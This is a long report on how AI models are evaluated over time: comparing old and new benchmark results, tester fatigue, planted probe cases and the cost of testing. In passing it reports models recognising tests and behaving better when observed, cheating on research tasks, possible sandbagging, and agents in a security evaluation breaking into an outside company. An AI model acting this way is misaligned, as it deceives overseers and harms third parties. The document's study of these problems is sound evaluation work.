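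### Are weaker models easier to trust?

If strong models recognise tests and invent ways to cheat, it seems sensible to collect as many results as possible from weaker ones, while their scores still mean what they appear to mean. Some evidence supports this. Longterm Wiki describes research on 15 open-weight models, ranging from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, which found that evaluation awareness rose with size according to a power law. Each tenfold increase in size multiplies awareness by the same factor, so the smallest models recognise tests far less often than the largest. The tricks that Mythos Preview used on Anthropic's research tasks were also new.

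But training matters as well as size. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that awareness rises during the later stages of training at several developers, including in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and apparently in the open-weight OLMo 3.1. A small model released in late 2026 has been through much more of this training than a large one from 2023. The argument is therefore a better reason to have tested old models than to test the cheap new ones that developers now expect to pass.

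Results from weak models can be inaccurate even when the models weren't deliberately underperforming. The biggest proportional change in METR's table was to the result for a GPT-4 model, which nobody would suspect of sandbagging. Early testers also had cruder scaffolds, so the scores they recorded are often too low.

An accurate baseline can make a bad comparison look trustworthy. Suppose an old model and a new one would each misbehave in 10% of real situations. The old model never recognises a test, while the new one recognises half of them and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will correctly measure 10% for the old model, then measure 5% for the new one and wrongly conclude that misbehaviour has halved.

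So the argument is only partly convincing. Early results are worth having mostly because they are hard to get once a developer has withdrawn the model or the test questions have leaked.

### Joining an old series to a new one

The simplest way to keep results comparable is to reuse some tasks. METR left 102 of its original 170 tasks unchanged in January. Anthropic ran its Firefox exploit test on Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and, according to the Mythos 5.1 system card, Mythos 5.1. Repeating tests in this way let Anthropic report that Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at skills such as writing exploits, though far ahead of Opus 4.8. However, fixed tasks become less informative over time, and when scores are near the maximum, a modest gain in score may hide a larger gain in ability. The most useful shared tasks are those on which both the old and the new models sometimes succeed.

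Evaluators can also run old models on new tests, as AISI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, but only if the models are still available. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January. Of the rest, some were no longer publicly available, others were far behind the leading models when released, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the scaffold. METR had used the old software to run the new tasks on o1-preview and an early GPT-4 shortly before OpenAI retired both models.

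METR reused its old estimates for the three oldest models, and the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. But both GPT-4 models had lower time horizons on the new tasks. If the three oldest models would have too, the doubling time should be shorter, though this is now hard to check. Open-weight models are safer reference points because an evaluator can download and keep a copy. Developers of closed models would have to preserve old versions and let outside evaluators use them.

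If two tests have no tasks in common, researchers can still link them through models that took both, using a conversion like the one between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Suppose models X and Y score 40 and 50 on an old index, and 12 and 17 on a new one. Five new points then equal ten old ones, and a later model that scores 27 on the new index would have scored 70 on the old one. But if Y had scored 18 on the new index instead of 17, the answer would be 65. A one-point error in Y's score changes the answer by five points because the later model scored so far above X and Y.

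Running more models on both the old and new tests would reduce the error in comparing their results, especially if the models cover a wide range of ability. A minor update or a mid-range model helps as much as a famous model of the same ability, which is a practical reason to test models that nobody worries about. Anthropic's AECI has too few models in common with the public ECI for anyone to compare the two indexes' scores.

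Linking tests can rank models more reliably than it can measure the distance between them because, as Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, equal steps in score may not be equal gains in ability. A five-point gap is especially doubtful when the two scores come from different tests. For time horizons, Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots beside the estimates so that readers can judge whether human time still measures difficulty well as tasks get longer.

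These measures don't help if the answers have leaked, so evaluators also keep test material private. METR keeps most of its tasks private and will test an open-weight model only through a hosting company that retains no data. Anthropic tests RNA design with unpublished sequences from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. Dyno has given the same exercise to 57 specialists since 2018, so the human baseline stays valid too. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in a test. Releasing a small share of the tasks is a fair compromise, because evaluators can then compare scores on the public and private tasks. A model that does much better on the public ones may have seen the answers.

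## Does regular testing make testers better or careless?

Testers' mistakes, such as setting the wrong context limit or fitting a curve incorrectly, can make old and new results hard to compare. Testers who run the same tests regularly have more chances to find these mistakes, but they may stop looking if the result is nearly always that the model is safe. This is an example of evaluation fatigue, in which testers and readers of results become less careful or less willing to do the work after many uneventful tests.

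AI testers have published accounts of what they learned from repeated rounds of testing, and a few include measurements. The best experiments on fatigue involve people in other jobs, such as searching luggage X-rays, so they apply to AI testers only by analogy.

### A fault worth six points

In late 2024, government institutes from the US, Britain and Singapore each ran the same tests on Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1 405B. One was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), to which all three belong, acknowledged that GSM8K was probably saturated. The network wanted to find out how well several teams could run one test together, and didn't expect to learn much about the model.

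The three scores differed by more than five percentage points, although every team had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The teams then exchanged code, read each other's logs, and found that their software picked out the model's final answer in different ways and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American score of 96.4% and the British one of 94.8%.

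The model's failure rate in Singapore's test had fallen from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than half of its apparent mistakes had been the testers'. A team working alone might have accepted the believable initial score of 89.9%. In a test of a dangerous ability, the same fault would have made the model look safer than it was.

This is good evidence for testing a model even when nobody needs the result. The teams could find the fault because they knew roughly what to expect and had other scores for comparison. It is also evidence for having two teams run the same test, which is different from having one team run it often.

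The American and British teams got different scores on a reading test because they put different amounts of effort into elicitation. The American team wrote detailed instructions and asked the model to reason first, and the model scored 82.7. With the British team's basic instructions, it scored 73.3. Neither team had made a mistake, so debugging could not remove the difference. The network concluded that testers should record such choices and report how much the results vary with them.

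### What the third exercise found

*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the network's second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third, which tested AI agents. The organisers changed some of their methods for the third exercise because of the second. They used two AI models as judges instead of one, and they hid the judges' verdicts from the human graders to avoid influencing them.

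One part of the exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of the tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the graders. In one case, a judge noted that the agent had begun to carry out a harmful task but still recorded an "outright refusal".

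The other part tested two open-weight models on hacking tasks. Seah and colleagues searched the records of failed attempts for phrases such as "service unavailable" and found signs of a fault in the test environment in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. In another, both models failed all ten times, and in at least one attempt the model couldn't download a file that a person could open in an ordinary web browser.

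An automated scan suggested this second problem was common. It flagged internet access failures in almost all of the roughly 40 hardest tasks in one set, but in very few of the easy ones. Some of the hard tasks may have been hard mainly because the model couldn't get the files it needed.

A sign of a fault doesn't prove that the fault caused the failure, and according to the report, more capable models would probably have found a way around many of these problems. That makes the faults more harmful in a baseline series, because if a weak model fails a broken task that a stronger one can work around, the difference between their scores will exaggerate how much models have improved. Ordinary progress could then look like a sudden jump in ability.

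These results show that repeated rounds uncover faults, but not that practised testers make fewer of them. Each exercise used different tasks, the third was much more complicated than the first, and there was no comparison group of inexperienced testers.

Testers can also learn lessons from practice that soon go out of date. In the third exercise, both models gained almost nothing from more than about a million tokens per hacking task. For one of them, the testers doubled the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million on the harder set of tasks, with hardly any change. A tester could reasonably have concluded that 2.5 million was enough, but a newer model that the UK's institute (AISI) tested could complete much longer tasks with 50 million. An experienced team that kept its old limit would have badly underestimated that model.

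### From lessons to rules

In July 2026 the network, by then renamed NAAIMES, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for other evaluators. Most of its advice corresponds to something that had gone wrong in the exercises. It recommends that testers start with small runs to catch bugs, keep complete logs, read the transcripts of failed attempts and compare early results with published scores. If an AI model grades the answers, it recommends checking a representative sample of the grades against human judgement.

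The guidance also warns against tuning prompts on the questions used for the final score, which it calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of a test's questions for tuning and the rest for the final score.

Regular testing makes it hard to keep the final set of questions separate from tuning. When a model fails a question in that set, a conscientious tester reads the transcript to find out why, and may then write a better prompt for the next model. After several models, the team will have tuned its methods to the final set, and later scores would rise partly for that reason. Testers can limit this effect by holding back some questions whose transcripts nobody reads, or by running the improved prompt on an old model too.

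The guidance records what experienced testers believe they have learned. It doesn't compare the results of teams that followed the advice with those of teams that didn't.

The same is true of *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in October 2024 after about a year of testing. To avoid rushing before a release, its staff had begun to write and review their methods, and even draft their reports, before they had access to the model. They could finish a round of automated tests within a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report. They also ran their tests periodically on public models to get baselines.

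The institute said it had learned from experience what access it needed from developers. It wanted a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, the ability to turn safeguards off, permission to train the model further, and regular conversations with the company's own testers. These requests are sensible, but the institute gave no earlier turnaround times or error rates for comparison, so readers can't check its claim that practice had made it faster or more accurate. It also described its system of quick and thorough tests as an ideal it was still working towards.

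### Anthropic's missed commitments

Anthropic's account from the same month is more useful because it describes failures. The company had reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety rules, and Anthropic listed four ways in which it had not fully complied:

- It finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline.
- It replaced the example tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
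- Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy mentioned, meaning a margin for further scaling before a model became dangerous.

Anthropic judged that all four failures posed minimal risk. The missed deadline matters least, but the others could affect the use of past results to judge later models. On the buffer, Anthropic admitted that its techniques couldn't confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

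Anthropic and one of its employees described the third failure differently. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic wrote that it might have been able to get "slightly better" performance with standard techniques. In a more detailed account, it said that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. But in an online discussion, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an employee who had worked on the policy wrote that "there was significant under-elicitation". The employee argued that the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation wouldn't have taken them across.

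That is a fair defence of the release decisions, but it does little to defend using the results as a baseline. If testers significantly underestimate one model and then improve their methods, the next model will seem to have improved more than it did. Someone who read only the announcement would have had no reason to expect this.

The review found real gaps in Anthropic's testing, and the company said it would track them systematically, but it has continued to find others. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had discovered oversights late in the process that put it at risk of underestimating the model, and said it wasn't confident that it had found every such problem. Some of these gaps may be unavoidable, because the models and the tests kept changing. For example, testers would not have learned from their experience in 2024 how to test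 a model with a much longer context.

The 2024 review also contains some direct evidence that testing too often can lower quality. Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds from three to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". However, this evidence concerns haste and doesn't show that frequent testing makes testers bored.

### Drills need emergencies

Other professions have better evidence that practice improves performance. One of the clearest examples is a before-and-after study of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which a baby's shoulder gets stuck during birth. It happens in about 2% of births, so a midwife or doctor may go a long time without seeing a case. A hospital in Bristol, England, required its maternity staff to practise on a mannequin. Tim Draycott and colleagues reported in 2008 that, among births with this complication, the share of babies injured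 fell from 9.3% before the training to 2.3% after it.

The study had no control group, so something else might have contributed. But the staff also used the recommended first manoeuvre in 87% of these emergencies after the training, up from 29% before it.

Routine testing of safe models resembles this training less than it seems to, because the Bristol staff practised the emergency itself, while a team that tests one safe model after another practises only the routine case. The team will get better at running the software, meeting deadlines and noticing technical faults, but it gets no practice at recognising a dangerous result, and nobody tells it when it has missed one.

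### Missing what is rarely there

In the best-known experiment on this problem, published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a target in images made to resemble baggage X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

Later researchers found the same effect many times. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists experiments with driving hazards, mammograms and images of skin lesions, as well as simple searches for one letter among others. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, trained radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible too.

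The effect may be even larger for extremely rare targets. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes results from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, which may partly explain why they missed so many.

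Researchers have proposed several reasons why people miss rare targets. People may give up sooner when they expect to find nothing. In some experiments, they get so used to pressing the "absent" button that they press it too quickly, and they can catch their mistakes if allowed to correct their last answer. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to wandering attention. The study had 60 participants and compared searches in which 10% or 50% of trials contained a target.

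These causes suggest different remedies in AI testing. If testers answer too quickly, a second look at their own work should help. If their attention has wandered for an hour, they may need shorter sessions or another reader.

The effect also changes what a test is worth as a gate. The search experiments suggest that testers become less likely to catch danger as it becomes rarer, but people who estimate a test's value usually assume that the chance of catching danger doesn't depend on how common it is. If AI testers behaved like the people in the 2005 experiment, detection would fall from 93% to 70%, and the test would lose about a quarter of its value on top of what it lost because danger was rarer. If they behaved like the players of the baggage game, this additional loss would be about 70%.

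### How far does the analogy go?

Neither figure is likely to apply to AI testing as a whole. Computers score many of the tests and apply the same rule to every answer. Most results are also numbers on a scale, so a tester can see that a model has moved closer to a threshold without spotting anything hidden. Participants in search experiments work alone and often spend only a few seconds on each image, while AI testers usually have days or weeks and can ask a colleague.

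But people still decide how hard to try to bring out a model's abilities, whether a failed attempt was the model's fault, and what the scores mean. Reading transcripts is the part of this work most like searching baggage. Someone might read hundreds of failed attempts to find the few in which the model nearly succeeded, cheated or ran into a broken tool. In the third joint exercise, one set of 79 tasks produced 790 transcripts for each model, more than most people could read with equal care.

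Testers increasingly use software to choose which transcripts to read. In October 2026 AISI introduced Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. If such tools work, more of the transcripts that reach a human reader will contain real problems, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect. An AI reader won't get tired, but it may be consistently wrong, like the lenient judges in the joint exercise. A person who has learned to trust it might never see the transcripts it passed over.

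Automatic scoring also allows a different kind of carelessness, because testers have the least reason to inspect a test that keeps giving the result they expect. The misnamed file would have kept causing failures in every round, with no change in the score to make anyone suspicious.

### Alarms that always ring

Hospitals have a related problem called alarm fatigue. Staff respond slowly or not at all because monitors produce so many alarms that need no action, whereas people in the search experiments miss targets because targets are rare.

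Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at an American children's hospital for a study published in 2015. They found that 87% of alarms from patients' monitors in the intensive care unit, and 99% on an ordinary ward, needed no action. Nurses who had received more of these alarms in the previous two hours took longer to respond to the next one. The study was observational, so the nurses may have been slower partly because they were busy. A nurse might also be right to finish another task first if 99 in 100 alarms need no action.

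AI testers can create the same conditions by setting their alert thresholds too low. Even with reasonable thresholds, a developer who tracks many abilities will get at least one false alarm from most ordinary releases. Thresholds also go out of date. On Anthropic's virology questions, Claude Sonnet 5 and three stronger Claude models all scored at least twice the level that the company treats as notable, so testers can't use that level to decide which of these models to worry about.

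When models routinely exceed an alert threshold, testers can reduce this problem by raising or retiring the threshold and watching for changes from the previous model instead. They should record their reasons, since retiring a threshold only because its alerts have become annoying would be a sign of the fatigue they were trying to prevent.

### Have safety reports become a formality?

If testers and their managers expect every model to pass, they will probably report that each one is safe whatever the results. Critics have made a similar point about the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published in 2025. They mainly complain that the companies gave test results and then declared the models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

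OpenAI's o3 did well on all four biology tests that the company reported, and matched or beat human experts on three. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, but didn't say what test result would show that they could do so. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in biology, and gave its scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which it had released with stronger safeguards, but a less capable model can still be dangerous.

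Critics also doubted that the companies had tried hard enough to bring out the models' abilities. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for its predecessor. METR had earlier scored that predecessor at 0.51, which is 0.30 higher than Anthropic's score for the same model and ten times the apparent improvement between the two models. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after it recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts.

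The companies have answered some of this. The Anthropic employee's reply about the 2024 tests, that the models were too far from the thresholds for weak elicitation to matter, would also apply to some later cases. But that reply only works if the company says where the threshold is and how much the score might rise with better elicitation. A gap of 0.30 between two testers' scores would cancel out a considerable margin below the threshold.

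Anthropic has since conceded part of the criticism. In February 2026, it wrote that ruling out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for AI research was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore promised to publish a separate sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, instead of relying only on a judgement that the model was below the threshold. This is a better response to uncertainty than repeating the usual conclusion, although it leaves out smaller models.

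Another proposed answer is to have outsiders check the reports. In the 2024 discussion, an Anthropic employee argued that no organisation could yet carry out a full audit. Someone from METR replied that METR's capacity was limited, but that the companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle. The companies have since given METR much better access, so this obstacle is now smaller, at least for the largest developers.

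None of this shows that fatigue caused the weak reports. Deadlines, commercial secrecy and a wish to release the product would produce similar ones, and critics found the same faults in reports on new flagship models, which would not have been dull to test. Not all the reports have become perfunctory, either. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview is more than 240 pages long, and in it the company openly states where it was unsure. Fatigue may be a greater risk for readers, who have to find any changed conclusions in a document of that length.

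To help distinguish a real assessment from a formality, the developer could write down before testing which results would change its conclusion. If no plausible score would do so, the test isn't serving as a gate, though it may still add to the baseline series.

### Planting a known danger

Airports try to keep their screeners alert with a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a false image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that the image was false. In the US, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take more training, according to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

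Researchers call such planted cases probes, and they are among the few remedies that have worked in experiments. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven approaches, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped people find rare targets was adding short bursts of trials in which targets were common and participants learned whether they were right. These bursts also led to more false alarms.

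Becker and colleagues instead scattered the planted cases among the real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students each did two blocks of 250 ordinary trials, looking for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of these trials contained a T. For about half of the students, the researchers added 50 trials to one block, all containing a T, and showed the students where it was after they answered. This raised the share of trials with a T in that block from 10% to 25%. These students found more of the Ts in that block's ordinary trials than in the other block's, with no significant increase in false alarms.

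In further experiments, where participants had to look for both a T and an O, planting one letter helped mainly with finding that letter. Eye tracking suggested that the probes drew people's attention to shapes like the planted one rather than making them search more of the image. The benefit also seemed to come from making people believe that targets were more common, and feedback alone couldn't explain it.

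Evidence from medicine is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases worked no better than having two people read each scan. An AI company that can do only one might therefore do better to have a second team repeat part of the testing, which is how the Singapore fault was found.

AI testers could use planted positives at several levels. The easiest is to slip transcripts with a known problem in among those that human reviewers or AI judges read. If only one real transcript in 1,000 contains a problem, a manager would have to add about 110 planted ones for every 1,000 real ones to match the 10% prevalence of the letter experiment. That may be too many for routine use, but a few are enough to measure how often reviewers miss them.

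A more demanding exercise uses a whole model. One team trains a model to do badly at some harmless skill unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. A second team runs its normal tests on this model and several ordinary ones, without being told which is which. The organisers then count how often the testers detect the hidden ability and how often they wrongly suspect an ordinary model. AISI has been experimenting with ways to detect sandbagging, and models like this are a natural way to test those methods.

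Planting models with hidden abilities would let testers directly measure the sensitivity of real tests. The case for routine testing depends heavily on this number, which Bova and colleagues couldn't infer from published evaluations. The measurement wouldn't be very precise. If a team detects 15 of 20 hidden abilities, the detection rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%. Repeating the exercise every year would also show whether the team was getting better or more careless.

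Becker's results suggest that a good score might still be misleading, because testers who have practised finding abilities locked behind a secret phrase may learn to look for signs of that trick. In a real model, an ability might be hidden in some other way, or it might not be hidden at all and only need a better scaffold than anyone had thought to build. The organisers would have to vary what they plant and include models whose abilities are hard to bring out for ordinary reasons.

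Becker and colleagues describe a study that eliminated the low-prevalence effect by asking people to pick the item that looked most like a target, instead of saying whether a target was present. Airports can't use this method because every bag would contain a suspect item, but it may suit AI testing, where no passengers are waiting. A reviewer could pick the most worrying transcript from each batch of 20, even if none seemed dangerous, and pass it to a colleague. However, when other researchers asked people to pick an item and then decide whether it was really a target, the effect returned at the second step. The colleague would therefore need to see some planted cases too.

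## What does regular testing cost?

The cost of testing depends mostly on the type of test. Running one model through a set of automated questions can cost less than $100, while a laboratory trial with human participants takes months. Adding a second team or having people read more transcripts makes testing more reliable but also more expensive. Published cost figures mostly cover fees for using models and renting computer chips, and seldom include staff time, which could easily be the larger cost.

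### What one evaluation costs

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives these costs for putting one model, usually with a scaffold, through a whole test once:

| Test | What the model does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | Answers automated questions in 42 scenarios | $85 to $10,926 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes 50 real software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Answers 165 questions that need web searches | $7.80 to $2,829 |
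| RE-Bench | Does research engineering (chip rental only) | $140 to $840 |
| MLE-Bench | Enters 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduces 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

Most of these tests measure general skills, but long tests of hacking work in much the same way. Costs vary widely because they depend on the model, the scaffold and the token limit. Spending more doesn't guarantee better elicitation. On a web-browsing test, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and got 40% of the tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42%.

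The best-documented large evaluation is the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a public comparison of AI agents. The researchers report spending about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks, which paid for 21,730 attempts at tasks, or about $1.84 each. Setting up a single benchmark had previously taken one person up to a week, and running one could take weeks if the tasks ran one after another. The team cut both to hours by building software that gave benchmarks a common interface and ran tasks in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines. They still had to discard the results from one scaffold because they found a serious fault in it only after paying for its runs.

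The $40,000 generally bought one attempt at each task. Eight attempts at each would cost about $320,000. Testers looking for a rare but dangerous success may need many more. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, they need about 300 attempts at the same task for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. That would cost about $550 at the leaderboard's average price. But *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that the cost per task on one coding test ranged from $0.08 to $32. At $32, 300 attempts would cost $9,600.

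All these figures are rough. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated the leaderboard's costs from 58,197 records, because inconsistent accounting had distorted comparisons between agents. The highest GAIA figure also leaves out discounts for reusing stored text.

Long tasks are likely to make testing more expensive as models improve. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, a single attempt at a week-long task would cost thousands of dollars. One pass through AISI's 96 hacking tasks, at its limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, would use up to 4.8 billion tokens and cost up to $4,800. With the old limit of 2.5 million, it would cost at most $240 but miss some of what the model can do.

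### Experts and volunteers

Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try by hand to get dangerous help from a model, has the fewest published cost figures. If ten specialists each worked a 40-hour week at $200 an hour, they would cost $80,000, not counting the analysis of their findings. Money may not be the main limit, since few people know enough about both biological weapons and AI models to do this work well. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Claude Haiku 5.5, which saved these experts' time but meant that no expert looked for what the tests had missed.

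Trials with human participants take the most time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 novices and 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a biosafety laboratory. If every novice had attended every session, they would have spent nearly 24,000 hours there in total. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, their pay would come to about $600,000, not including the cost of the laboratory, materials and staff.

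Even that trial was too small to rule out a large effect. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate in the group without AI models.

Other trials have been much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists laboratory trials with only 8 and 10 participants. Developers can save more money by leaving out the laboratory, as the AI company Reflection did before it released its Beam model. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared how well Beam and Kimi K3 helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus. The scoring covered 14 elements that a workable plan should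 contain, but nobody tried the plans, and the company acknowledges that the results aren't statistically significant. A trial like this is affordable before a release, but it could easily miss a real difference between the models.

*Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, published by the research organisation GovAI, is an account by someone who helped run the trial with 153 novices. It identifies a shortage of skilled people, especially those who can manage the operation, as the main barrier to more trials, ahead of cost. It recommends running a trial every six months, separately from the release schedule, because long studies don't fit between releases. The laboratory work in the 153-novice trial ended in August 2025 and the results appeared the following February, so a developer who waited for them would have delayed its model by months.

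### A thousand runs at METR

METR's time-horizon tests are an example of how testing takes up staff time. Staff first arrange access to the model. For an unreleased model, they set up access controls and deal with unfamiliar behaviour in the developer's software. For an open-weight model, they find a suitable hosting company. They then choose a scaffold and fix failures that the model didn't cause.

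METR's main test gives the model six attempts at each task, or about 1,000 runs in total. The runs should take about a day, but staff often have to restart them because the software breaks or a task needs repair. Staff then check whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated. AI models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers examine those before METR calculates a result.

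The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. The runs should take only a day, so faster computing would save little time unless METR also found quicker ways to repair tasks and review suspicious runs.

METR's costs are harder to establish. When the philosopher Toby Ord asked what it cost to run its benchmark on each model, METR replied that this wasn't a simple question. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's prices, 1,000 runs would cost between $1,800 and $32,000, and METR's longest tasks could cost more. Neither figure includes pay for the people who do most of the work.

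METR's limited capacity leaves gaps in its series. Between February and early May 2026 it published results for seven new models, but it still had none for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. It sensibly prioritises tests that help assess the risks of AI acting on its own, but a model that seems ordinary can become important later. Opus 4.7's score on Anthropic's index was part of the evidence that Claude Mythos Preview might be a one-off step. A METR result for Opus 4.7 could have provided a check on that evidence, although by then METR's tasks were too easy to measure such strong models precisely.

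### How testing compares with training

For a leading developer, the computing cost of most tests is tiny compared with that of training. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of training a frontier language model at $50 million to $100 million. The $40,000 spent on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covered nine models, is 0.04% to 0.08% of that. Eight attempts at each task would raise the share to between 0.3% and 0.6%. A large developer can't plausibly cite computing costs as a reason to skip a routine test. Developers don't usually publish the full cost of a release, so outsiders can't compare the cost of testing with it.

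For a small organisation, testing a model can cost more than making it. Many models that people believe to be safe are further-trained copies of open-weight models, and the further training can cost less than a PaperBench evaluation. Academic groups, journalists and even government institutes may also not be able to afford to check a developer's results, which may leave the developer as the only one who runs a test.

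Testing models partway through training also multiplies the cost. The Pythia project released 154 saved versions of each of 16 small language models, or 2,464 in all. Researchers noted that testing so many versions could cost more than training the models. In Ndzomga's data, one agent's median costs on seven benchmarks add up to about $800. Testing every Pythia version at that price would cost about $2 million.

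### Delay, new tasks and side effects

If a release has to wait for a test, the developer may lose far more from the delay than it spends on testing. Competition then puts pressure on testers to work faster. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites a Financial Times report that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who also said that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources. We can't tell from their account how much the shorter period reduced the quality of the tests, but neither METR's usual process nor a laboratory trial would fit into a few days without leaving something out.

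A fixed waiting period would protect testers from this pressure. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers wait at least 10 days, possibly rising to 90, before using a new model internally for anything except safety testing.

METR's latest doubling time for time horizons, 3.6 months, allows a rough estimate of the competitive disadvantage from waiting. If two developers were otherwise level, a 10-day wait would leave one using models with time horizons about 6% shorter than the other's, and a 90-day wait would leave it with horizons a little over half as long. The proposal reduces this disadvantage by covering only models that are substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so it would exempt most minor updates. Evaluators can also test models after release, as METR often does. This avoids the delay,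 but the results can't be used to stop the release.

Routine tests also take staff time away from harder ones. Suppose a team has two biologists for ten days before a major release. If they spend three of those days repeating a test on a cheaper model, they have 30% less time for the new one. This is a strong reason to automate routine tests where possible, though somebody still has to investigate odd results.

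Evaluators must also keep building new tasks as models outgrow the old ones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that its original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, so it needed new ones. Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. For example, if METR wanted two successful human times for each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours, it would need 2,400 hours of skilled work. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, that would cost $480,000, before paying for failed attempts.

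Publishing results also has risks. A detailed account of a hacking test can help an attacker choose a model and scaffold. Internal research data can help competitors, and Anthropic gave this as its reason for redacting parts of METR's study of Anthropic's research.

A test can cause harm. According to Fortune (2026), agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into an outside company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, and OpenAI then paused some training.

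### Asking fewer questions

Testers can save money by asking each model only the questions that reveal most about it. This method, called adaptive testing, comes from educational testing and uses item response theory. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version for medical questions. A computer picks the first question at random and estimates the model's ability from its answer. It then asks the unused question that would be most informative at that level of ability, updates the estimate and repeats. It stops when the test meets a condition the researchers set in advance, such as a required precision.

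The standard error of the estimate is roughly 1/√*I*, where *I* is the total information from the questions asked. If each question has a discrimination of 2, testers would need 12 questions that the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly to reach a standard error of 0.3, or 59 easy ones that it has a 95% chance of answering correctly. In practice they would need a few more than 12, because the computer needs a rough estimate of the model's ability before it can match questions to it.

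*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) cites research in which adaptive selection cut the number of questions by up to 90%. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), a test with adaptive stopping used 32% fewer questions and cost 39% less than an adaptive test of fixed length.

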